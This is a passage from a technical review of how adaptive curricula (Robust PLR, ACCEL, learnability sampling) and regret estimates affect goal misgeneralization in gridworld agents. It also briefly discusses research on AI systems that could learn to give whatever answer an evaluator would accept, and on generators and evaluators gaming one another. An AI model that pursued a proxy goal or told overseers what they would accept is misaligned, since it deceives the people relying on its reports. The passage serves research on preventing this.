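| 0.01% | 160 | 310 | 500 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 31 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None possible |

Almost all of the potential gain comes from replaying levels, since drawing more of them only doubles the supply. At a base share of 0.001%, a distinguishing level appears about once in 390 drawing cycles, so the first one arrives, on average, about 3% of the way through the run, leaving plenty of time to replay it.

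If the base share of disambiguating levels is zero, replay cannot raise it. Every level in the buffer has the cheese in the corner, so a mouse that walks straight to the corner has no regret in any of them. Replay can still improve the mouse's navigation, but it cannot correct a wrong goal.

How much the buffer can raise the share of distinguishing levels also depends on its size. Even if it kept every distinguishing level it received, the 31 drawn at a base share of 0.001% would fill less than 1% of its 4,096 places by the end of the run, the 310 drawn at 0.01% about 8%, and the 3,100 drawn at 0.1% about 76%. At these base shares, collecting levels can therefore raise their share of the buffer to at most about 760 times α, and the share is lower earlier in the run. To raise the training share further, the program must also replay them more often than the other levels in the buffer.

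Whether the ranking raises the training share of high-regret levels above their share in the buffer depends on how the program fills a batch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set β and ρ to 0.1, as Jiang and colleagues had for Procgen. This gives the top-ranked level 99.9% of the probability that depends on score. If a level can appear repeatedly in a batch, the top-ranked level fills about 230 of the 256 places. If each level can appear only once, it fills one place, and staleness determines nearly all the others because lower-ranked levels get so little probability from their scores. The training share then stays close to the share in the buffer, and most of the amplification comes from which levels the buffer keeps.

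### Results in the three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran Robust PLR with two ways of estimating regret. One is exact, because a program calculates the best achievable return in each maze. The other uses the highest return the mouse has ever achieved in that level, so a designer could also use it in environments where the best return is too hard to calculate.

Robust PLR raised the training share above the base share in both cheese environments with either estimate. In Keys and Chests, it did so with exact regret but not with the estimate based on past returns. The distinguishing levels in that environment have few chests, so the mouse seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the program underestimates the return that was possible.

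This amplification was often enough to correct the mouse's goal. In Cheese in the Corner, Robust PLR generalized correctly at a base share of 1% with either estimate, while domain randomization needed about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization succeeded at 1%, regret-based methods also worked at some lower shares.

The extra steps spent scoring new levels probably don't explain the advantage. A Robust PLR run takes about 600 million steps in total, three times as many as the domain randomization run it is compared with. But at the lowest shares in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization still lagged behind most of the adaptive methods after 1,500 million steps.

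Under robust PLR, the training share still fell as the base share fell, and below some threshold the mouse went back to pursuing the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, that threshold is below 1%. Robust PLR was the least robust of the adaptive methods overall when it estimated regret from past returns. With exact regret, the base share could go lower before the mouse went back to the proxy.

Theorem 2 guarantees robustness at any base share, so these failures mean training did not reach a minimax regret policy. The theorem assumes an adversary that can choose any level in the level space, but Robust PLR's adversary can choose only from the levels it has drawn and kept. At a base share of 0.001%, it draws a distinguishing level only once in hundreds of drawing cycles, and may then discard it if the regret estimate is too low.

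Robust PLR could also amplify distinguishing levels that cover only a small part of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited the off-corner cheese to a square around the corner. Domain randomization failed this test, but the adaptive methods increased the share of these restricted levels, and in some cases the mice learned to find cheese well outside the square. Training more often on a narrow set of distinguishing levels can therefore sometimes be enough to teach the broader goal.

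### Blind spots in the cheese-position maps

For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the mouse for 512 steps with the cheese in each of 122 positions. They mapped the results separately for each combination of training method and base share, and the colour of each cell shows the average return when the cheese was there.

The mouse generally found the cheese in more of the maze with more advanced methods and with higher base shares. It did so in more of the maze with robust PLR than with domain randomization, but some maps still had areas where it failed to find the cheese.

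If a mouse fails when the cheese is in 6 of the 122 positions and succeeds in the rest, its average return is only about 5% below the best possible, but its worst-case regret is almost as high as if it ignored the cheese everywhere. Its average return would also drop sharply if the cheese were in those 6 positions more often after deployment.

A limited supply of distinguishing levels may explain some of these failures. Their generator is about equally likely to put the cheese in any of the 169 cells. At a base share of 0.001%, the 31 distinguishing levels in a run would cover only about 28 cells, or 17% of the grid. At 0.01%, the 310 levels would cover about 84%, but mostly with one to three examples per cell. At 0.1%, each cell would have about 18 examples. Replaying a maze thousands of times adds no new cheese positions, so the mouse has to generalize from the ones it has seen.

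Each map comes from a single mouse, trained in the first of eight runs, and all the maps use the same walls and starting cell. They show that blind spots occur, but not how common they are. Another mouse trained the same way could have blind spots elsewhere, or none.

### Memorizing the replayed levels

Repeated play could also let the agent memorize levels without learning the intended goal. A mouse could learn the route to the cheese in each of the buffer's 31 distinguishing mazes, and so have no regret in them, but still pursue the proxy goal by walking to the corner in every other maze. Domain randomization avoids this problem because the mouse almost never plays the same maze in two cycles. Qiu and colleagues found a similar difference in supervised learning between a fixed dataset and a continuous supply of new examples.

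For PLR, Jiang and colleagues advise using a score that falls as the agent revisits a level, since replay could otherwise collapse onto a few levels and the agent could overfit to them. Regret falls this way if the agent learns the level, so a maze the mouse has mastered isn't replayed endlessly. But regret falls just as much if the mouse has only memorized the route.

In their experiments, replay reduced overfitting. They measured the *generalization gap*, the return on training levels minus the return on new ones. PLR had a smaller average gap across the 16 Procgen games than uniform sampling, and Jiang lists the reduction as statistically significant in seven of them. In a harder maze task, PLR with 6,000 training levels led to higher returns on new levels than uniform sampling from the full set of about 4 billion.

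In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of memorization by measuring the *mutual information* between the agent's internal representation and the set of training levels. This indicates how much the representation reveals about which level the agent is in. Agents with higher mutual information tended to overfit more. Prioritizing levels by value error kept mutual information lower than uniform sampling did.

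This evidence is encouraging, but most of it compares two ways of sampling from the same fixed set of levels. The agent also sees every level many times when it samples uniformly from 200 levels. In the gridworlds, robust PLR replaces a constant supply of new mazes with replays from a buffer, so it could increase memorization compared with domain randomization even if PLR reduces it on Procgen. The Procgen and mutual-information results also concern replay by value error rather than regret.

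The gridworld results provide more direct evidence at a base share of 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each mouse on 256 distinguishing levels drawn separately from the generator, so a mouse that had only memorized its training mazes would have done badly. Robust PLR succeeded on this test in Cheese in the Corner, where about 31,000 distinguishing levels were available to the buffer over the run.

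At much lower base shares, failure could have at least two causes. The mouse may have trained on distinguishing levels too rarely to learn to fetch the cheese in them, or it may have memorized the few that it replayed. Comparing its return in the buffer's distinguishing levels with its return in new ones would help to tell which. Low returns in both would suggest too little training on them, and more replay might help. High returns only in the buffer's levels would suggest memorization, and the mouse would need a greater variety of distinguishing levels.

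## Editing and generating levels that random sampling rarely yields

A buffer can replay a rare distinguishing level but cannot create new ones like it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) proposed making new levels by editing old ones that have high regret, a method called Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL).

### How ACCEL works

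ACCEL draws and replays levels as Robust PLR does, and adds an editing step:

1. The program replays a level from the buffer, and the agent trains on it.
2. The program makes a few random changes to a copy of the level, such as adding or removing walls.
3. The agent plays the edited copy without training on it, and the program estimates its regret there.
4. If the estimate is high enough, the copy goes into the buffer.

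The program can later replay the copy and edit it again, so small changes accumulate. In their maze experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues started from empty rooms, and edits could add or remove walls or move the goal. They tested the agents in mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any in training. ACCEL agents reached the goal in 53% of episodes, compared with 25% for Robust PLR. When controlling a simulated two-legged robot on rough terrain, ACCEL agents scored almost three times as high as Robust PLR agents. These tests measured capability and did not distinguish agents pursuing the true goal from agents pursuing a proxy.

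ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly, so that a high-regret level has many high-regret neighbours. This is mostly true of distinguishing mazes. If a corner-seeking mouse ignores cheese on the far side of the maze, it will usually still ignore it after ACCEL adds or removes a wall, unless the new wall seals the cheese off. But moving the cheese out of the corner can raise the mouse's regret from zero to nearly 1 in a single edit. Because regret doesn't rise gradually between ordinary mazes and distinguishing ones, ACCEL has to find its first distinguishing maze by chance, and can then edit that maze to produce more.

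### Multiplying a rare level

In the gridworlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 small edits to each copied level. An editing cycle follows every replay cycle, and there is on average one drawing cycle per replay cycle, so a run in either cheese environment produces about 1.6 million randomly drawn levels and as many edited ones. At a base share of 0.001%, only about 16 of the drawn levels are distinguishing, half as many as in a Robust PLR run.

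Copying can more than make up for this. Suppose the program replays each of the 4,096 stored levels about once every 16 replay cycles and keeps every edited copy of a distinguishing level. The number of distinguishing levels then doubles about every 11 cycles, so a single one could multiply to fill the buffer in about 140 of the run's 6,100 replay cycles. Robust PLR cannot copy levels, so at the same base share its buffer would hold at most about 31 distinguishing levels by the end. Real growth depends on which levels the program replays and discards, but randomly drawing one distinguishing level can be enough.

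### Four editing rules

How much the edited copies help depends on what the edits can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four editing rules. In Cheese in the Corner, an ordinary edit adds a wall, removes a wall or moves the mouse's starting cell, but leaves the cheese where it is.

- **Identity** makes 12 ordinary edits.
- **Constant** makes 11 ordinary edits and then places the cheese afresh, in a random open cell with probability α and otherwise in the corner.
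- **Binomial** gives each of the 12 edits a one-in-twelve chance of placing the cheese afresh in that way. About 35% of copies get only ordinary edits.
- **Unrestricted** makes 11 ordinary edits and then moves the cheese to a random open cell.

The table shows the share of edited copies that would have the cheese away from the corner, before the program discards any copies. Here *s* is the corresponding share among the levels it copies.

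| Rule | Share among copies | If *s* = 50% and α = 0.1% | If *s* = 0 and α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | *s* | 50% | 0 |
| Constant | α | 0.1% | 0 |
| Binomial | 0.35*s* + 0.65α | 18% | 0 |
| Unrestricted | About 99% | 99% | 99% |

Identity edits preserve whatever the buffer has gained, while constant edits discard it each time. Consistent with this, mice trained with constant edits did worse on distinguishing levels than mice trained with identity edits, and mice trained with binomial edits fell in between.

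Identity edits prevented goal misgeneralization in all three environments when regret scores were exact, at every positive base share tested, down to 0.001%. The edits failed in Keys and Chests when regret was estimated from past returns.

The success at 0.001% is striking because identity edits never move the cheese. All the distinguishing mazes in such a run descend from about 16 drawn ones, so the cheese appeared in at most about 16 places outside the corner, roughly a tenth of the grid. The mice still did well on new mazes with the cheese anywhere. Widely varied walls and starting cells may therefore compensate for having few cheese positions, and may also make individual mazes harder to memorize.

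### When the base share is zero

If the random generator always puts the cheese in the corner, the first three rules can never move it, but unrestricted edits can. With unrestricted edits, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator produced no such levels, under both ways of estimating regret.

This does not show that ACCEL can discover a kind of variation the designer left out. The generator never moved the cheese, but the editor did so in every copy. Since ACCEL scores about as many edited levels as drawn ones, roughly half the candidates in Cheese in the Corner had the cheese away from the corner before ACCEL used regret to select any. Domain randomization needs only about 10% of such levels in that environment, so a designer with this editor could have used it as a random generator and got good results without measuring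 regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe unrestricted edits as a baseline that simulates an editor that can explore levels independently of the training distribution.

The designer does not need to know the proxy goal but must make the relevant feature editable. This is easy for the position of a goal in a maze, which Parker-Holder and colleagues' editor routinely changed. The relevant feature is easier to overlook in Keys and Chests, where the unrestricted edit switches between levels with few keys and levels with few chests. A designer who had seen only levels with three keys might fix that number in both the generator and the editor. Levels with ten keys would then lie outside the level space, and the minimax regret guarantee would not cover them.

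An editor that can change every feature, but rarely changes the less obvious ones, might be a useful compromise. If one edited maze in 10,000 had its cheese moved to a random cell, a run would produce about 160 such mazes, and ordinary edits could then produce variants of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Distinguishing levels of only one kind

The distinguishing levels a generator supplies may cover only a small part of what the agent will meet later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such a case by confining the off-corner cheese to a square around the corner. With a 3 by 3 square, the cheese can be in only eight cells besides the corner, about 5% of the grid.

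The adaptive methods sometimes succeeded in this test, where domain randomization always failed.

The reward alone cannot explain those successes. As in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse that searches only the corner *area* loses no reward in training. The base share for this broader proxy is zero, and neither replay nor identity edits can raise it, because both leave the cheese inside that area. Mice that later found cheese elsewhere must have done so because, with their network and training algorithm, seeking cheese was easier to learn than searching an area.

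Amplifying a narrow kind of distinguishing level can thus remove one proxy goal, but inductive bias then determines which goal replaces it. If the designer wants the reward to determine the goal instead, the levels must also penalize the replacement.

### Varying the task as well as the level

The mouse always has the same task, but *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) extended replay and editing to pairs of a task and a level. Each level is a set of rooms containing balls, keys, squares and doors of various colours. A task is an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", which the program represents as a series of stages. The agent receives the task along with its view of the room, and gets a reward when it completes the last stage.

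The program can edit the level by moving objects or adding rooms, and edit the task by changing, adding or removing a stage. It can also make a new problem from a partly successful attempt. For example, if the agent reaches the ball but not the square, reaching the ball can become a separate, easier task, or the agent can start a new problem from where it stopped.

When the program chose tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because most tasks required objects that were missing from the level or out of the agent's reach. Domain randomization trained agents mostly on impossible problems, and they solved almost nothing. With Robust PLR and ACCEL, the solvable share of the buffer approached 100%, and the agents did far better. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues built tasks only from objects in the level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and domain randomization caught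 up. As with the mouse, adaptive selection mattered most when useful levels were rare.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how many problems agents could solve, including the hardest ones and 150 designed by hand. Their main experiments did not set a true goal against a proxy, so the 2.7% refers to solvable problems, not to problems that distinguish the two. Varying the task could still help expose proxies. If the ball is always beside the door, an agent told to go to the ball may learn to go to the door. Telling it to go to a key on the other side of the same room makes that habit fail without changing the level. This works only for agents that take instructions, and only if the instructions vary in a way that exposes the proxy.

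Some useful changes may also require several edits at once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that ACCEL's performance fell by about 40% when it made one edit at a time, and that it needed to edit both tasks and levels to do well. Moving an object that the task requires may make the task impossible in that level until another edit changes the task to match.

### Levels imagined by a world model

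Editing levels requires a simulator that the program can control. Without one, researchers may be able to use a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the agent will see after each action. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, trained such models on a million recorded steps from each of seven video games, including CoinRun, and then trained agents entirely inside the models. The recordings covered 200 levels per game and came from expert, mediocre and random players.

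Each entry in their buffer consists of a starting situation from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine from there. Replay favours entries in which the agent did better than it had predicted. On new CoinRun levels, the agents averaged a return of 6.20, compared with 5.36 for agents trained in the same world model with random starting situations and lengths. The method also outperformed this baseline in the other six games.

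These experiments did not test for proxy goals. An agent that only runs to the right also does well on new, ordinary CoinRun levels. The method can choose where an imagined episode starts and how long it lasts, but it cannot move the coin. Güzel and colleagues note that the quality of imagined situations depends on how diverse the recordings are.

Even if a world model generated a level with a coin in the middle, the reward in that imagined episode could be wrong. The reward comes from a second network, trained on the same recordings. If every recorded coin is at the end of the level, that network may learn to predict reward for reaching the end. It would then reward a proxy-seeking agent in the levels that should correct it.

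### Language models that write environments

A language model can program a whole environment, including its rules and reward. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model both to write such environments and to solve them. As the *designer*, the model writes a game or a set of simulated software tools in Python, and a short hint. As the *agent*, it attempts the environment with and without the hint.

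The designer's score is based on an estimate of regret:

score = average return with the hint − average return without the hint

In one game, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the game's score was the difference, 0.35. An environment scores close to zero if the agent has mastered it or cannot solve it even with the hint. The hinted agent takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist.

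Using hints could avoid PAIRED's problem with shared proxy goals. A hint to look for the cheese could make a corner-seeking mouse succeed in the far-side maze, which would give the maze a high score. But the hint comes from the same model, with the same weights, so if the designer overlooks the distinction between cheese and corner, its hint probably won't include it either, and the score falls back to zero.

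The score that Liu and colleagues used in training also has a second part, which could favour ordinary environments over distinguishing ones. The hint-based estimate has a weight of 0.4. The other 0.6 rewards environments that the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time, and falls off outside that range. Compare two cases:

- In a distinguishing environment, the agent always fails without the hint and always succeeds with it. The hint-based part contributes at most 0.4.
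- In an ordinary environment, the agent wins half the time with or without the hint. The hint-based part contributes nothing, but the difficulty part contributes the full 0.6.

If the difficulty part of the score is zero when the agent never wins, the ordinary environment scores higher. The target range helps keep environments learnable, but it may make the designer less likely to write ones where a proxy goal fails completely.

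Liu and colleagues measured capability. Training raised their largest model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for training on the best fixed set of environments. These tests don't measure which of two goals the model would pursue when the goals conflict.

A language model that designs environments may use only a small part of the vast space of possible programs. Liu and colleagues gave theirs random documents on mathematics and science as inspiration. Without the documents, it once produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By their measure of diversity, 100 environments generated with the documents were equivalent to 68 different ones, while 100 generated without them were equivalent to only 4. So although a language model can avoid the limits of a hand-written editor, it may still never produce the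 variation that separates two goals.

### Goals that no available level separates

If two policies earn the same return in every level that the generator and editor can produce, they also have the same regret in each of those levels, so selecting levels by regret cannot favour one over the other. Training longer, replaying more often or using a stronger adversary does not change this. Which policy the agent learns depends on inductive bias, or on information other than reward.

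Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training AI systems to report honestly what they believe. Feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training produces an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but not sunshine, which nobody measures. A system that reports its own best estimate and one that gives whatever answer an evaluator would accept can behave identically on every question the developers can check but differ about sunshine.

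Developers can sometimes find ways to check more of the world. Astronomers had to infer Neptune's position until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. A sunshine sensor would do the same for the weather system, as a new kind of edit does for the mouse. Friedl and colleagues doubt developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

### Wrong rewards in generated levels

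Even when a distinguishing level is available, its reward can be wrong. Suppose the designer's program checks whether the mouse is in the top-left cell, because the cheese has always been there. The reward is then correct in every ordinary maze but wrong in every maze where the mouse can reach cheese elsewhere.

If 0.1% of mazes were faulty in this way, they would have little effect under domain randomization, because a mouse that always goes to the cheese would lose at most 0.001 of its average return. They would do much more damage under an adversary that maximizes regret. A cheese-seeking mouse would have high measured regret only in the faulty mazes, so the adversary would store them, ACCEL would copy them, and the mouse would learn to ignore the cheese. The adversary would thus teach a wrong goal through the same mechanism that corrects one when the reward is right.

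Errors in only some of the rewards could also have a large effect, because searching for high regret tends to find those errors. Suppose the reward is wrong in one in ten of the off-corner mazes. A corner-seeking mouse has no measured regret in those, so the adversary begins with the correct nine-tenths, and the mouse learns to fetch the cheese. The faulty mazes then have the high measured regret and start to fill the buffer. If the mouse cannot tell them apart from the others, no policy does well in both, and the adversary has reason to keep choosing the faulty ones.

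The risk is greater when a program writes the rewards. Liu and colleagues check that each environment runs and, for simulated tools, that every success criterion is achievable. These checks catch broken or impossible environments, but not a reward that runs without error and expresses the wrong goal. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that policies, generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. They recommend assessing the quality of the feedback and of the generated tasks separately from the model's capability. In the mouse example, a person could inspect a sample of the highest-regret mazes, where faulty rewards would accumulate.

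### Methods that need no reward in distinguishing levels

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in new levels. The agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. A proprietary algorithm compared these recordings with the earlier training and produced two possible reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each.

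After the person chose one of the two rewards, the agent trained on its own estimate of it and got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. The standard agent got it in 59.1%, and an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without the person's choice, got it in 65.4%. The method still needed levels in which the coin was away from the end, though it didn't need a correct reward in them. An editor such as ACCEL's could supply such levels.

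If no such levels exist before deployment, the agent must get its information another way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for the best action, at a penalty. They also cite Starace's work on describing the task in ordinary language to make the intended goal easier to learn than the proxy. Asking for help works only if the agent detects that it needs help, and a distinguishing level can look ordinary. For example, the cheese can move from the corner to the far side while the walls and the mouse's starting cell stay the same.

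## How errors in regret estimates change the supply

Robust PLR and ACCEL keep the levels with the highest estimated regret, so an error in the estimate changes which levels the agent trains on. Calculating true regret requires the best achievable return, which is rarely known outside small mazes, so researchers have proposed several substitutes. Some of these give low scores to levels that could correct a wrong goal.

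### Seven ways to score a level

Several substitutes use the *critic*, another name for the agent's value function. Let V(*s*ₜ) be its prediction at step *t*, and γ the discount factor. The critic's error at that step is:

δₜ = reward at step *t* + γV(*s*ₜ₊₁) − V(*s*ₜ)

The *advantage estimate* adds up this error and the later ones, giving less weight to those further ahead:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

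It is positive if the episode went better from step *t* onwards than the critic predicted, and negative if it went worse. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count.

In the formulas below, R_max is the highest return the agent has received in the level, R_latest is the current policy's average return there, R* is the best achievable return, and *p* is the fraction of episodes in which the agent succeeds.

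| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | average of \|Aₜ\| over the episode |
| Positive value loss | average of max(Aₜ, 0) |
| Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) | average of R_max − V(*s*ₜ) |
| Best-ever minus latest | R_max − R_latest |
| Exact solver | R* − R_latest |
| Learnability | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Maximised negative advantage (MNA) | *S* × average of Gₜ |

Absolute value loss, the original PLR score, doesn't generally correspond to regret and can favour policies with erratic results, so Jiang and colleagues replaced it in Robust PLR with positive value loss and MaxMC. They warn that positive value loss is highly biased because it compares the agent with predictions about its own, possibly poor, policy. MaxMC reduces this bias by using the highest recorded return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the next two scores in the gridworlds. Their best-ever score resembles MaxMC but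 subtracts the agent's actual returns instead of the critic's prediction.

MNA comes from Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. It looks for points where an episode seemed to be going well and then went badly. For a stretch of *n* steps starting at step *t*:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = highest value of [reward over the first *j* steps + γʲV(*s*ₜ₊ⱼ)] for any *j* from 0 to *n* − [reward over all *n* steps + γⁿV(*s*ₜ₊ₙ)]

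Gₜ is the average of these over all *n*, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ. Suppose the critic's prediction rises to 0.9 as the agent approaches a door, then falls to zero when time runs out. If the 0.9 was correct and the environment is deterministic, a return of at least 0.9 was possible from there, so regret is at least the size of the fall.

A critic that overestimates value would give high scores to unsolvable levels. Mead and colleagues therefore multiply the score by *S*, which is 1 if the agent has ever solved the level and 0 otherwise.

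### A worked comparison

This comparison uses figures calculated from the formulas for an invented case, not experimental results. A corner-seeking mouse plays a maze with the cheese on the far side. Reaching the cheese is worth 1, with no discounting. The critic has learned from mazes where the mouse usually gets its reward, so it predicts a return of 0.9 at every step. With λ set to 1, Aₜ is the final return minus 0.9.

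In the first column, the mouse has never reached the cheese. In the second, the mouse reaches the cheese by accident in 10% of episodes and has done so at least once. The last column shows an ordinary maze with the cheese in the corner. The mouse always solves this maze, and the prediction is the same, 0.9.

| Score | Far side, never succeeds | Far side, succeeds in 10% | Corner, always succeeds |
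|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Absolute value loss | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| MaxMC | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best-ever minus latest | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Exact solver | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

When the mouse has never solved the distinguishing level, only absolute value loss and the exact solver give that level a high score. Positive value loss and MaxMC rank it below the corner maze that the mouse has already mastered. MNA scores it zero because the factor *S* is zero; without *S*, the score would be 0.90.

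These failures are hard to avoid. If walls sealed off the cheese, the mouse's returns would still all be zero. Every score except the exact solver's depends only on the agent's record and the critic's predictions, so it can tell the two mazes apart only if the critic predicts different values for them. A score that favours levels the agent has never solved will tend to fill the buffer with impossible ones, as absolute value loss would here, but excluding all unsolved levels will also exclude distinguishing levels in which the proxy fails every time.

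An occasional accidental success improves some scores far more than others. The best-ever-minus-latest score jumps from zero to the true regret, and MNA comes close to it. Positive value loss and MaxMC improve little, because the critic already predicts 0.9 and a return of 1 is only slightly higher.

If the critic instead predicts 0.1, the mouse's true average, MaxMC rises to 0.90, which is the correct regret. Positive value loss and MNA both become 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as learnability. These three measures are equal for any success rate *p*, as long as the prediction is correct and stays constant through the episode. Returns above and below the prediction then cancel out on average, so the positive and negative parts of the advantage are the same size, *p*(1 − *p*).

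A more accurate critic does not help if the mouse never succeeds. The critic would predict zero, so absolute value loss would also fall to zero, and only the exact solver would give a positive score.

Even the best-ever minus latest score works only if the level stays in the buffer for a while. If the mouse completes only one episode when it first plays a level, its best and average returns are equal, so the score is zero whether or not it succeeded. At a 10% success rate, the mouse needs about 22 episodes for a 90% chance of at least one success. A program that quickly discards low-scoring levels may drop the level before then.

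### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues got good results from ACCEL with the exact solver. With the best-ever score, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization, which draws levels at random. The editing rule that sometimes redraws the number of keys and chests did equally badly with the best-ever score, which also points to the estimate as the cause.

Distinguishing levels have fewer chests, which makes a high return less likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a mouse has three keys and stumbles on each chest with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. In an ordinary level with ten chests, it finds at least three, enough to use all its keys, about 62% of the time. In a distinguishing level with only three chests, it has to find every one, which happens 2.7% of the time.

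The score can therefore rank levels in the wrong order. For example, a mouse might spend so long collecting keys that it opens exactly one chest every time it plays a particular distinguishing level. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but its best-ever return equals its latest, so the score is 0. In an ordinary level, it opens two chests on average and once opened three, so the score is 1. The program keeps the ordinary level and may discard the distinguishing one.

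Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage here, since the biased estimates distorted its choice of levels even more than Robust PLR's. ACCEL makes edited copies of levels that score well, so when a level scores well by mistake, ACCEL adds more like it. The copies may also be more prone to this error. A replayed level builds up a record of returns, but an edited copy is a new level, and if it starts without a record, its best-ever return comes from a single short trial.

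The exact solver avoids all this by computing the best route. With three of one object and ten of the other, there are 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten, 6 ways to order the three objects of the scarcer type, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that each chest follows a key. The solver evaluates all 21,600 combinations using the shortest paths between objects.

### Scores that track success instead of regret

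Navigation experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside Keys and Chests. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the common scores in JaxNav, a simulation of wheeled robots that steer around obstacles to a goal using laser distance readings. With the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and scored each one.

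MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often scored as highly as ones it could still learn from. In the worked comparison, for example, positive value loss is highest for the mastered corner maze. The robot therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve.

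Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings, which makes its return hard to predict. The mouse sees its whole maze, so its critic may be more accurate, and the result may not fully apply to the gridworlds.

They also tested what happens when the regret estimate is accurate. In JaxNav the robot either reaches the goal or doesn't, so regret is roughly 1 − *p* in a solvable level, where *p* is the robot's success rate, and zero in an unsolvable one. Training on the random solvable levels with the highest 1 − *p* matched their best method in the single-robot tests, both on the robot's worst levels and on hand-designed ones. When unsolvable levels were included, the same score worked poorly because impossible levels scored highest.

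For tasks with a single reward, a designer may only need to know whether a level is solvable, rather than calculate its best return. Solvability is often much easier to check, or to guarantee when building the level. In the worked comparison, 1 − *p* with such a check would give the never-solved far-side maze a score of 1 and the sealed pocket a score of 0. This shortcut does not work for Keys and Chests, where the best return depends on how many chests the mouse can reach and how quickly.

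### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability, gives up on estimating regret. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. They explain the formula as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, *p*, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − *p*. With the default settings, the method works as follows:

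1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current policy in each for 2,000 steps.
2. Calculate *p*(1 − *p*) for every level and keep the 1,000 highest.
3. Train for 50 updates, taking half of each batch from those 1,000 levels and half from new random ones.
4. Discard the 1,000 levels and start again.

To test robustness, the researchers drew 10,000 new solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and tested the agent on those again. In single-robot JaxNav, agents trained with different methods had similar success rates across all levels, but those trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels. They also had the best worst-level results in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, although most methods were about equal on hand-designed mazes. Choosing levels for learnability outperformed the alternatives with several robots at once, too.

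Prioritizing levels by learnability would probably be much less effective at amplifying rare distinguishing levels. If a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese on the far side, the level has zero learnability and gets no priority. If the mouse reaches the cheese by accident in 1% of episodes, the level would outrank the mazes the mouse has mastered, but only after the program observes a success. In the mouse's mazes, 2,000 steps allow about 15 full-length episodes, which would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one such success.

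Amplification is also limited even when every distinguishing level scores highly. Keeping 1,000 levels out of 5,000 can raise the share of distinguishing levels at most fivefold. Half of each batch is random, so while distinguishing levels are rare, their share of training can be at most (5 + 1)/2 = 3 times the base share. A base share of 1% would rise to at most 3%, well short of the roughly 10% that domain randomization needs in Cheese in the Corner. Robust PLR's buffer has a far higher limit because it collects levels over the whole run instead of discarding them every 50 updates.

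Drawing more candidates would raise the limit. Mead and colleagues drew 25,000 levels for each selection of 1,000, which allows up to 13 times the base share. Using learnability as the score in a lasting buffer would also help. The random half of each batch does guarantee that the training share never falls below half the base share, however misleading the score.

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote that learnability had not been studied in the context of goal misgeneralization. The two 2026 score comparisons below do not fill this gap, because one tested learnability only for capability and the other did not include it.

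### Negative advantage on rare levels

Mead and colleagues designed MNA for environments in which a small subset of levels requires an extra skill. They added a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the only route and the agent has to fetch the key first. These mazes resemble distinguishing levels in that a habit that works in almost all levels fails in a rare subset. However, an agent that fails to fetch the key lacks a skill, whereas a corner-seeking mouse has the skill it needs but pursues the wrong goal.

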